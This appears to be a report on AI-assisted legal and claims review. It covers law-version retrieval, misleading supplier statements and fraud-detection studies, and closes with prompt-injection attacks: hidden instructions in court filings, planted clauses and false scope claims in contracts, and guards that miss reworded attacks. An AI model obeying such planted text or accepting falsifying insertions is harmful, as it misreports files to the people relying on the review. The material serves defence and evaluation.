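Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, measured how much the wrong version of a law harms a model's answers. They first checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed. Then they gave 13 open models the provisions that a court had relied on, once in their current wording and once as they stood on the day of the decision. Three language models graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale used for Thai bar examinations.

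| Change since the decision | Points lost by reading current law |
|---|---|
| Amended, wording only (331 cases) | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed (428 cases) | 0.45 |
| Repealed (424 cases) | 0.79 |

These losses are modest on average, but stronger models lost more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 1.35 points on repealed law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues think this is because strong models base their answers on the text they receive, so the loss should grow as models improve.

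The loss is also easy to miss. Where the rule had changed, the score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because an amended section usually keeps its number. A check that the model cited "section 116" will pass whichever version of the section the model used.

### Naming a version and checking one

In the Thai test, the system chose the version for the models, so the test doesn't show whether they can choose it themselves. Li and colleagues tested this ability in LexKairos, the benchmark of Chinese law that also supplied the day-counting scores. In one task, the model had to name the version of a given statute that was in force on a given date. In another, it had to say whether a specific version was in force on a given date.

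| Task | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the version in force | 60.0% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| Check a given version | 66.9% | 90.8% | 64.2% | 92.9% |

Reasoning helped a great deal with checking but hardly at all with naming. In about 85% of naming errors, the statute was right but the version label was wrong or missing. GPT-5.4 mostly left the label out when it didn't use reasoning, and reasoning made it leave out fewer labels but invent more. Checking is easier to get right by guessing, since it has only two possible answers, but the contrast still suggests that a system should look up the versions in a register and never ask the model to recall them.

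### Searching with and without a date

Retrieval supplies the text a model doesn't remember, but an ordinary search can return the wrong version. Successive versions of an article of law often differ by only one number, so a search that ranks passages by similarity can barely distinguish them. For example, article 219 of the French tax code set the corporate income tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, and successive versions lowered it in steps to 25% from 2022.

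The German study compared several kinds of search. Gemini 3 Pro drafted 697 questions from real amendments, and legal reviewers accepted 312. Of these, 115 depend on changes after 1 November 2024, so they test for staleness. The other 197 require an older version of at least one provision.

The models answered without retrieval, with web search, or with passages from a collection of dated statutes. For the last method, a program took the date from the question and removed every version that was not in force on that date before searching the rest for relevant paragraphs. The table gives the share of answers whose legal conclusion got full marks. The older-law rows cover the 113 questions about a single provision.

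| Questions | Model | No retrieval | Web search | Filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Law changed after training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| Older law governs | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older law governs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| Older law governs | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Some of the correct conclusions in the first column were lucky, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer. GPT-5.1 got 40% of its conclusions right, but its legal reasoning didn't earn full marks on any question. The column also understates what the models can do, because the prompt told them to use only the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. Without retrieval there were no such texts, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

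Filtering by date gave the best result in every row, and accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the filter in a smaller test. Even with the filter, only 48% to 75% of answers in these five rows got full marks for applying the right version. An added method, in which the model picked paragraphs from the statute's table of contents, did about as well as the similarity search.

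Web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 considerably on older law but did not help GPT-5.2. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on cases after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Web pages tend to show the current text of a law, and Fan and colleagues found that search agents rarely put a date in their queries.

The other methods showed no significant difference between earlier and later cases, so Prior and colleagues call their evidence for recency bias mixed. The contrast with TALD-Bench may come partly from the questions, since the German ones are short and state the date of the event plainly, while a Chinese case file can contain many events. A wrong answer about older German law may also mean that the model never learned the old text, rather than that it is biased toward the new one.

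*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about past versions of the French tax code. Average accuracy was 3.0% from memory, 2.7% with a search of current law and 98.3% with a search that took the date into account. The first two figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary questions, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed from memory and that, with one exception, the current text could not answer. The third figure suggests that models can find a rate or threshold almost every time if they have the right date and a complete collection of versions. But each question stated its date, and most also gave the article number, so the test largely left out the hardest part of a real review, which is working out which date and article apply.

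### Checking whether a document is current

A review system may use a second model to check that the documents cited in an answer were in force. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four models on this task, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each model received a question with a date, an answer citing a standard, and the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. In some runs it also received the old standard's entry in a register of replacements.

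With a correct register, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup would have caught all of them. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements, so the register listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

| Model | No register | Register says "in force" | Same register, with a warning that it is incomplete |
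|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models followed the register even though they had been given the newer document, and most of the time they accepted the citation without comment. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, barely helped. The warning restored most of the catches for three models, but it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5 went from none to eight false alarms on 48 standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

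Recency bias was almost absent here. When the question gave a date before the old standard was replaced, making that standard the correct one to cite, three of the models raised no false alarms and Claude Opus 4.5 raised three in 48. In a pilot, an older model, Qwen 2.5 32B, had wrongly objected to 43 of 48 such citations. Newer models can evidently compare dates when the task is explicitly about dates. They had trouble in TALD-Bench when the prompt didn't indicate that the date mattered.

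Gaps in a register of internet standards are easy for a model to detect because a replacement often repeats most of the old title and summary. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, which would make a gap harder to detect.

### As-of filtering step by step

As-of filtering selects the version of the rule that was in force on the relevant date before the model applies it. The German and French tests automated the middle part of this procedure, but someone who knows the law usually has to handle the beginning and the transitional rules.

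1. Find the decisive event. A model can list the dated events in the file, with a quotation for each, but the rule determines which one counts. The German program could take the date straight from the question because the questions were short. In a file with a contract, an amendment, an acceptance record and a claim, it might take any of four dates.

2. Fix the as-of date and record which event it comes from. One file can need several. Under China's transitional rules, old law generally governs a contract signed before the Civil Code took effect, but the Code governs a dispute about performance that took place afterwards.

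3. Select the versions in force on that date. A version qualifies if start ≤ as-of date < end, where "end" is the first day on which it no longer applies. The collection must include repealed rules and rules that have not yet taken effect, each with its dates. Akarajaradwong and colleagues advise putting this filter in the search itself and not in the prompt, so that the model never receives the wrong text.

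4. Apply the transitional rules. A new law may spare older contracts, or it may reach back to earlier events. Chinese courts, for example, can apply the Civil Code to earlier events where it better protects people's rights or fills a gap in the old law. The clause that says so is often in the newer law, which step 3 has just removed. The system therefore has to fetch the transitional clauses of later versions separately. They may change the decisive event, in which case the reviewer goes back to step 1.

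5. Ask the model to apply the selected text to the facts. The prompt should contain the version's dates along with its wording, and the answer should repeat them so that a reviewer can check the version as well as the section number.

The program should stop unless exactly one version remains after step 4. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a working system with a similar safeguard. The system stores effective dates and the links between versions as separate fields, which people review, and it generates an answer only if the remaining texts fit the question's date and scope.

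The filter can still let through an outdated rule if nobody has entered an amendment in the register, because the old version then has no end date and passes step 3. Each rule should therefore have a "last checked" date, and the system should treat the rule as unconfirmed if the as-of date is later than the last check.

The as-of date has to be chosen case by case. *NitiBench+* filters by the date of the court's decision, which suits its purpose, but some of the laws the courts cited had already been repealed by then. A claims office that always used today's date, or always the filing date, would make the same kind of mistake in every case that began under an older rule.

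### Which time limit the supplier has

The supplier's file shows how much depends on the first step. If the program selected a rule only by the day it took effect, these would be the results:

| As-of date | Rule selected | Last day to file | Claim of 3 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, 14 March 2023 | Six months | 28 February 2025 | Late |
| Acceptance, 31 August 2024 | Six months | 28 February 2025 | Late |
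| Filing, 3 March 2025 | Nine months | 31 May 2025 | Wrongly accepted |
| Any later decision date | Nine months | 31 May 2025 | Wrongly accepted |

A clause in the newer rule limits it to contracts signed from 1 January 2025, so the signing date determines which rule applies. A reviewer who started from the filing date would still reach the right rule by reading that clause in step 4. The signing date should come from the authority's own copy of the contract, because a supplier could misstate it.

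The transitional clause fits into a short program:

```
from datetime import date

# months allowed, signed from, signed before
versions = [
    (6, date.min, date(2025, 1, 1)),   # start date to be confirmed
    (9, date(2025, 1, 1), date.max),
]
signed = date(2023, 3, 14)             # contract
matches = [v for v in versions if v[1] <= signed < v[2]]
```

Only the six-month version matches. The file doesn't show when that rule took effect, so someone has to confirm in the official register that it already covered contracts signed in March 2023 and that no other amendment came in between.

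In this file, the acceptance date and the signing date give the same answer, so the file can't show whether a program uses the wrong date. A better test is a contract from 2023 with goods accepted on 15 January 2025. The correct deadline is 15 July 2025, but a program that used the acceptance date would give the supplier until 15 October. A second test should use a contract signed in February 2025, for which nine months is correct and a model with outdated information would reject some valid claims.

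## Weighing statements written to mislead

The supplier's cover letter also says that an auditor confirmed the total of €1.35 million. A program can show that this total differs from the sum of the invoices, but not whether an auditor confirmed it. If no auditor did, the sentence is a false assertion, an untrue statement presented as fact.

Suppose two suppliers send identical letters saying that an auditor confirmed their totals, but the auditor confirmed only one. Someone who has only the letters has no basis for treating them differently, and will be wrong about one of them whether they accept both or reject both. A more capable model or longer reasoning can't help, because the difference between the two cases isn't in the text.

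The same point in terms of probability is

odds of falsehood after reading = odds before reading × P(text | false) / P(text | true)

If 5 in 100 supplier statements are false, the odds that a given statement is false are 5 to 95 before anyone reads it. When dishonest suppliers copy the wording of honest letters, that wording is about as likely to appear in a false statement as in a true one, so the odds after reading stay at about 5 to 95.

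Many false statements do leave traces, such as a contradiction or an impossible date, and a model can find some of them.

### Four ways to mislead

An advertisement for a holiday flat can mislead in at least four ways:

| Method | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "200 metres from the beach", when it is two kilometres | A map |
| Borrowed authority | "Recommended by the tourist board", which has never heard of the flat | The tourist board |
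| Selective omission | Quotes the three good reviews and leaves out the 20 bad ones | The full list of reviews |
| Favourable framing | "Bookings up 50% this year", from two to three | The number of bookings |

The last two examples contain only true statements, so checking each statement separately will not show that they are misleading. True statements can mislead AI agents too, as *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports.

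The emphasis in US company filings can give a wrong impression, whether or not anyone intends it. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compared filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025. The number of passages about AI grew about sixfold, but the number describing AI in actual use grew only about threefold, so their share fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. A model that treated frequent mentions of AI as evidence of use would overstate how much use had grown. The study did not check whether the systems existed, so even the passages about actual use are only claims.

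### False evidence and borrowed authority

Models usually reject a bare falsehood but often believe one that comes with good supporting evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into false claims. Language models then invented supporting evidence and revised it until it looked credible. The models under test rated how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 to 5. These are GPT-5's average ratings:

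| Type of false claim | Claim alone | With invented evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious falsehood | 1.19 | 2.86 |
| Accurate context with invented details | 1.70 | 3.65 |
| Subtle distortion | 1.94 | 3.91 |

Belief in the false claims rose by an average of 93.0% across the seven models tested. Evidence produced by an earlier method barely changed GPT-5's ratings, so the quality of the fabrication mattered a great deal. In 29% of cases, the models also replaced a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one.

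GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be more careful. It is also debatable how far these results show bad reasoning. If most evidence is honest, a reader who can't check it should believe a well-supported claim more than an unsupported one.

Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model first assess what the writer of the evidence might be trying to achieve, and pass on a warning. Such a warning could also make a model give too little weight to honest evidence, so anyone who adopts this method should also test it on honest files.

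A claim's supposed source can affect whether a model accepts it, as can the evidence for it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it presented the claim as the user's own belief. The official result of a lookup tool was particularly persuasive, but most models followed a user who merely reported such a result almost as often.

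A supplier can write "the register confirms this" in a document even if nobody has searched the register. A review system should therefore store what a document claims about a record separately from what a program retrieved from that record.

Models rate some statements as more credible than others. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three older models rated genuine news 2.1 to 2.4 points higher than real misinformation on a seven-point scale. But a model's training data may include information about public events, while it is very unlikely to show whether a particular supplier's auditor confirmed a particular total.

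### The Purdue study of compliance documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, Purdue University, November 2026) tested models with false information in a setting closer to regulatory review. The models turned source documents into compliance and other industrial documents, such as hazard summaries, inspection reports and customs classifications. The testers inserted text meant to make the model falsify information, leave something out, leak confidential details, break the required format or override its task.

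Misleading insertions succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials on five models. In all six tasks, insertions that falsified information succeeded more often than any other kind, with rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance planning. GPT-4o accepted all of the falsifying insertions, while the most resistant model, a Claude Sonnet model, accepted 45% of them and no more than 5% of any other kind.

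Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it looks like an ordinary correction. People often tell a model to correct a detail, whereas a request to abandon the task stands out. These insertions are partly instructions, so the rates don't show how often a model would treat a false statement as true without an instruction.

The study's files were small and synthetic. Models wrote five files for each task, and people then reviewed and edited them, so the 3,000 trials used only 30 source documents. Real files are longer and messier, and may contain other evidence that contradicts the false value. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and three of the others are small open models of a similar age or older. Current models may do considerably better.

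The scoring program only searched each output for telltale text, so it could have counted a model as deceived when the model repeated the text just to warn about it. In half the trials, the insertion was in the prompt, which a supplier normally can't edit. Those insertions worked 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for insertions in the source document.

The study shows that a model's resistance to suspicious requests is a poor predictor of its resistance to false facts. Watson and colleagues recommend checking information against several sources.

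### Fraud in the wording of annual reports

A whole report may reveal deception even when no single sentence does. Managers who are hiding something may write more vaguely or cheerfully than others, and researchers have long looked for such patterns in the sections where managers discuss a company's results.

Amin and Aßenmacher (2025), in *Do Companies Reveal Their Own Fraud?*, built a public data set from these sections of US annual reports. They labelled a report fraudulent if the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had stated in an enforcement release that the company committed fraud during the period the report covered. After removing sections with little content, they had 68,894 texts, of which 2.3% were fraudulent.

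Two standard classifiers, trained on reports up to 2008 and tested on reports from 2011, predicted fraud poorly from the text. One of them, a random forest, had 97% accuracy with five of the six text representations, but only 64 of the 2,408 test reports were fraudulent, and its other scores match those of a classifier that flagged nothing. Both classifiers did better with financial figures and other tabular data than with text, although the tabular test set was slightly larger.

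This split separates reports by year but not by company, so the classifiers could have trained on earlier reports by companies in the test. Classifiers using text did badly even with that possible advantage. However, none of the systems was a current general-purpose model reading the report directly.

In *EDINET-Bench*, Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Japanese annual reports, with no company in both the training and test data. They labelled reports as fraudulent based on the reasons companies gave for later amending them. Even the leading models did only marginally better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method, although they could use the financial tables as well as the text. More than half of the test reports were fraudulent, so the share of flags that are correct would be much lower in ordinary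 use, where fraud is rarer.

A November 2026 study shows how a text score can look more informative than it is. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed) examined 109 calls in which executives discussed results with analysts before their company had to correct its accounts. It matched each call with two from companies that made no such correction. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a system ranks a company that later corrected its accounts above a matched company that did not.

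| Test | Text of the call | Public facts about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Companies kept apart | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Trained on earlier years, tested on later ones | 0.572 | 0.594 |

The public facts included the company's size, age and losses, and whether it had changed auditor or filed a report late. Adding the text to these facts did not detectably improve the results, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful improvement. Calls from two to three years earlier scored about as high as the last call before the correction. The classifier had probably learned to recognise risky kinds of companies more than signs of an approaching correction.

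A language model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.665, but it had an unfair advantage. It identified the exact company in 66% of the transcripts, even though Efe and colleagues had hidden the names of companies and people. It scored 0.651 when given only the company's name and the date. Because the model was released after the corrections, its training data may have included some of them. Most such corrections concern honest errors, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can detect fraud.

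Other work is more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in fraud detection textual analysis of 10-K filings* (2025) reports promising results from BERT, an early language model, trained on the tone, consistency and readability of US reports. *Financial statement fraud detection via large language models* (2025) found that tracking how reports changed over 30 years improved detection on average. Wording may therefore help an office decide which reports to examine first, though it can't show that a particular sentence is false.

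All studies of this kind also have a problem with their labels, because undiscovered fraud counts as clean and a model may lose points for correctly flagging it. Amin and Aßenmacher found that fraud came to light about six and a half years after it began, on average. *Unearthing Financial Statement Fraud* addresses the problem by using news coverage to label suspected fraud that no authority has confirmed, although news reports can be wrong too.

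### Passages that mislead without a plain falsehood

The lowest detection rates come from AuditFraudBench, the benchmark built from SEC fraud cases. Liu and colleagues gave eight models 294 real passages that had misled investors, for example by crediting growth to customer demand without mentioning that the company had recorded sales too early. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of the passages, and the best model, a Qwen reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, flagged 24.5%.

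Every passage in this test was misleading, so the test can't measure a false positive rate. The Qwen model may be better at detecting misleading text, or it may flag more passages of any kind. The people who labelled the passages had the SEC's findings or the corrected accounts, while the models had only the passages. If honest companies write similar passages, leaving most of them unflagged may be reasonable based on the text alone.

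In another task, the models received the company's explanation for its results along with financial evidence from the original and corrected accounts. All eight called at least 97% of the explanations misleading. This fits the argument that outside evidence lets models detect misleading statements, but doesn't prove it, because all 34 explanations were misleading and a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The models were also poor at explaining what had really caused the results.

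### Wording adapted to machine readers

Companies respond to how others read their filings. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites 2023 research that found companies adjusted their writing once machines were commonly the first readers of filings. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) mentions early evidence of a link between the machine-readable tags companies choose and how many of their investors use AI.

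When companies adapt their reports to automated screens, much of the change may be harmless or even useful, since clear tables and consistent labels help every reader. But it weakens any screen that relies on style. If fraudulent reports tend to sound more positive and a screen flags positive language, a company can tone down its wording without changing its accounts. A screen tested on reports from before its introduction will then seem more accurate than it is on new ones. A company can't as easily change a bank's payment records or a customer's copy of an invoice.

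Companies can also disclose an awkward fact where it is likely to have little effect. *Reading Is Not Using* distinguishes between a model's ability to find a disclosure when asked and its use of that disclosure in a judgement. A footnote that corrects the impression given by the main text may therefore do little good, even if the model can quote it. For important claims, the reviewer should ask the model which passages in the file weaken the claim, then include those passages in the question about the decision.

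### People and outside records

One objection is that people are also bad at judging misleading text. Wan and colleagues asked human experts to rate the invented evidence in their study, and the experts judged 89.5% of it credible. It would be unfair to reject a model for failing a test that experts also fail, and a model may well match a person when both have only the text.

But investigators can look beyond the text by telephoning the auditor, requesting bank records or visiting the warehouse. Liu and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves out how auditors ask for more evidence and revise their judgements as it arrives. According to a fraud examiners' report that Amin and Aßenmacher cite, most fraud comes to light through tips from people involved in it or close to it.

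A model can have some of the same advantages if it has access to a company register, a payment ledger or the authority's own contract files. The useful comparison is therefore between reviews with outside evidence and reviews without it, whether a person or a model does the reading.

An outside record used to check a claim has to be independent of the person making the claim. If a supplier provided the register entry, its agreement with the supplier's letter adds little evidence. Agreement between two letters from the same supplier also adds little. A missing entry doesn't prove a claim false, because registers can be incomplete or out of date. The program should run the search itself and save the original response, so that nobody has to rely on a model's description of the record.

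### Checking the auditor's confirmation

The first step is to record who made the statement. If the extraction record has a field called "auditor confirmed total" with the value "yes", a claim has become a fact, and every later step will treat it as one. The entry should look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An auditor confirmed the total of €1.35 million |
| Made by | The supplier, in the cover letter |
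| Who can confirm it | The auditor, whose name is not stated |
| Evidence received | None |
| Status | Not checked |

A model can draft such entries for a whole file. The office can't check them all, so it should start with claims that would change the decision if they were false. Any rule that requires an auditor's confirmation should accept only the status "confirmed", and nobody should enter that status without evidence from outside the supplier's file.

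The reviewer then asks the supplier for the auditor's name and signed report. The auditor's contact details should come from a professional register, because a dishonest supplier could put an accomplice's phone number in the letter. Asking the auditor which amount they confirmed, for which contract and on what date is better than asking whether the letter is correct, because a simple "yes" could hide a misunderstanding.

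| Auditor's reply | What follows |
|---|---|
| "I confirmed invoices of €1,350,000" | The confirmation is real but conflicts with the invoices in the file, so the reviewer compares both sets with the authority's copies |
| "I confirmed that the contract and amendment add up to €1,350,000" | The supplier's statement is true, but it doesn't support the amount invoiced |
| "I confirmed nothing" | The statement appears to be false, and an investigator has to find out whether it was a mistake or a lie |
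| No reply | The status stays "not checked" |

The second reply would make the letter an example of favourable framing. A model given only the letter could not distinguish it from the other three.

If the authority refuses payment because the supplier filed three days late, it doesn't need the auditor's confirmation, since that can't make the claim timely. It may still want to ask the auditor, because a false statement about an auditor would be a reason to look more closely at the supplier's other claims.

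## Keeping instructions in a document from steering the review

A supplier's cover letter can contain instructions to the model as well as claims about an auditor. Prompt injection is text in a document that acts as an instruction to the model reading it, for example to answer a question in the writer's favour. A model that follows such an instruction may misreport a file even if the file's figures are all correct.

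### One stream of text

A review system sends the model the office's instructions and the supplier's document as one sequence of tokens, and the model computes each next token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark where the document begins, but the marks are only more tokens in the same sequence. Developers also train models to give priority to the office's instructions, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the document but does not rule it out.

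Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent solution because they don't inherently distinguish instructions from data.

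Planted instructions are especially hard to spot in legal documents, which are full of legitimate commands. Contracts set out obligations on almost every page, and many clauses override others. Some contracts now include instructions for AI reviewers for harmless reasons. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, give the example of a clause instructing automated reviewers to include the contract's effective date in every summary. A screen therefore can't treat every command, or every mention of AI, as an attack.

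### Attempts that courts have found

In August 2026 a Connecticut judge sanctioned a plaintiff who was representing himself for hiding instructions to AI models in his filings. The decision, which Berman (2026) quotes in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, describes the text as "invisible to a human reader while remaining fully legible to any software". According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), the judge noticed odd blank areas while reading the filings on paper. The plaintiff said he was auditing the court's AI, but he hid more text after a warning, and the judge withdrew his right to file electronically.

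A labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará had already penalised a similar attempt. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) puts the penalty at 10% of the value of the claim and says the hidden text targeted AI tools preparing the other side's defence, while Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) says it targeted the court's own AI systems. In June, *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) from CNJ, the council that oversees Brazil's courts, proposed measures to prevent, detect and respond to such text. By August, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) was using its AI hardware to analyse prompt injection, according to its *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026).

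We know of these cases because someone noticed the text, so they can't show how common prompt injection is or how often it works. Heimann and colleagues found few documented real-world cases. Test results vary by model, as they did in the Purdue study of compliance documents. Techdirt reports that lawyers tried hidden instructions on several models and found that some quickly flagged them and others did not.

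A model can notice that a document is odd and still act on hidden text in it. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless test in which two current AI assistants prepared answers to an algebra quiz. The file contained a sixth problem that was not visible on the page. Both assistants noticed that the document was odd but solved the hidden problem anyway.

### Eleven guards on real contracts

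An injection guard is a separate classifier that screens text before the main model reads it. In November 2026, Heimann and colleagues at the contract-review company Ivo AI published the first false positive rates for such guards on legal contracts. They ran 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones through eleven guards that anyone can download. Most of the guards read a contract in pieces of 512 tokens, and a contract counted as flagged if any piece scored above the vendor's threshold.

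To measure detection, they took 60 contracts from each set and made altered copies with nine different planted instructions. The instructions all concerned one review question, whether the contract commits a party to measurable service levels. They compared each altered copy with its own original because a guard's score depends heavily on the contract. For one guard, about 97% of the variation in scores came from differences between contracts.

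The last column of the table gives the AUROC for these pairs in the private set, where 1 means the altered copy always scored higher than its original.

| Detector | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Paired AUROC, private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.681 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 0.828 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 |
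| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 |
| Prompt Guard 2-22M | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.513 |
| Five text patterns | 0.29% | 0.00% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.000 |

The guards that flagged almost nothing missed the attacks, so they were no better than those that flagged nearly everything. None of the eleven guards beat a set of five simple text patterns on every measure. The patterns match publicly known attack phrases and caught 22.2% of the attacks, or two of the nine instructions. They are a low standard to compare against, and David C warns against relying on phrase blocking because an attacker can always reword an instruction.

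Horizon Labs' guard, trained specifically on documents, had the best AUROC of the eleven. But on the private contracts it also scored 0.833 when the added text was harmless, so it was in large part detecting that someone had edited the contract.

### Why the guards failed

Splitting a contract into pieces increases false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags each piece with probability q, independently of the others, it flags a clean contract of n pieces with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A typical contract in the study had 13 pieces, so a guard that wrongly flags 1% of pieces would flag about 12% of clean contracts that size. For a clean contract as long as the longest in the study, 358 pieces, the probability would be 97%. Suppliers with long contracts would face more suspicion just because of the length.

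Heimann and colleagues gave the two worst guards ordinary contract text of increasing length. Both flagged almost everything once the text reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is less than a sentence.

Most of the other guards reacted to wording more than to what an instruction would do. Heimann and colleagues tested this with 504 sentences that combined different purposes, addressees, styles and topics. They subtracted each guard's flag rate on harmless instructions from its rate on harmful ones. The difference was 27.9 percentage points for the best guard, Wolf Defender, and 97.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Five of the eleven guards flagged harmless instructions more often than harmful ones. Adding one well-known attack phrase raised the average score of Prompt Guard 2-86M by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the rest of the sentence asked for.

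Surrounding text also made instructions harder for guards to detect. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four blunt instructions when given them alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them. The five instructions worded more like contract clauses were hard to detect even alone. No guard that left most clean contracts unflagged recognised more than two of them.

A guard's good result on one review question doesn't carry over to another. When Heimann and colleagues changed the question from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's score rose from 0.369 to 0.765 and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. ProtectAI's second version also flagged about 100 times as many clean private contracts as its first. An office should therefore test a guard on its own documents and questions, and repeat the test after each update.

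### Using a language model as the screen

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than the guards when asked whether a passage was directed at an automated reader and would distort the review. It flagged no clean contracts and always scored the altered copy above the original. It also did not flag the harmless request to report the effective date, which the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged more than 80% of the time.

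Opus's zero false alarm rate on clean contracts is probably based on fewer contracts than the table suggests. Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% don't match any whole number of contracts in the full sets, but they equal one and three out of 60. If both Claude models read only the 60 originals in each set, Opus had no false alarms in 120 contracts, and its true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

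Heimann and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which Haiku screens every passage and Opus checks only those that Haiku flags. Using Opus for everything would have cost 6.5 times as much at October 2026 prices. The cascade caught 90.0% of the altered contracts, raised no false alarms on clean ones and accepted the harmless request. The saving is large because most passages are clean and never reach Opus. But Opus can't correct Haiku's misses, because it never sees them.

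Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, which may do better. But the planted instructions were fixed in advance, and none was written to defeat this screen. The study also measured only detection, not how often a reviewing model would have obeyed the instructions.

### False claims about what the reviewer may examine

Some planted text states, without giving any command, that a subject lies outside the review or is already settled. A model that believes this may skip the subject. Heimann and colleagues call these statements unauthorised scope claims and tested three of them. All eleven guards failed to detect them. Two guards flagged them, but those two flag nearly everything and also flagged the originals.

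Language models caught some of the scope claims. Haiku caught more than Opus, which applied the test too strictly. If Opus checked Haiku's flags in a cascade, it would probably overrule some correct ones, so it may be better to send these flags straight to a person.

A more reliable defence is for the office to set the scope of the review, so that text in the document can't change it. The office decides which questions the model must answer, and a program checks that every question has an answer with a source location. If a contract says that some terms are in a separate letter, the model should record that as a claim and the reviewer should request the letter. The study left out plain false assertions, which need the outside checks described for the auditor's confirmation.

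### Whether anyone can solve the problem completely

Security agencies and AI developers doubt that prompt injection can be eliminated. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully prevented, and advises against using language models in systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. In the same statement, OpenAI was optimistic that responding quickly to new attacks could reduce the risk over time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*.

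OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains why screening has limits. As models became better at resisting blunt commands, attackers began using the methods of con artists. Screening usually misses these more developed attacks because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The contract study by Heimann and colleagues seems more hopeful, but it concerns different attacks. It used short texts about one question, while OpenAI describes attacks developed against AI agents with access to email and other tools.

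Even a screen that catches 90% of attempts is weak against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Investigating the first detected attempt and limiting what a successful one can do are therefore both very important.

In May 2026, six security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) notes that agents inherit the weakness from the language models they are built on. The agencies recommend strict limits on what agents can access, human oversight and using agents only for low-risk tasks.

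### Checking and converting the file first

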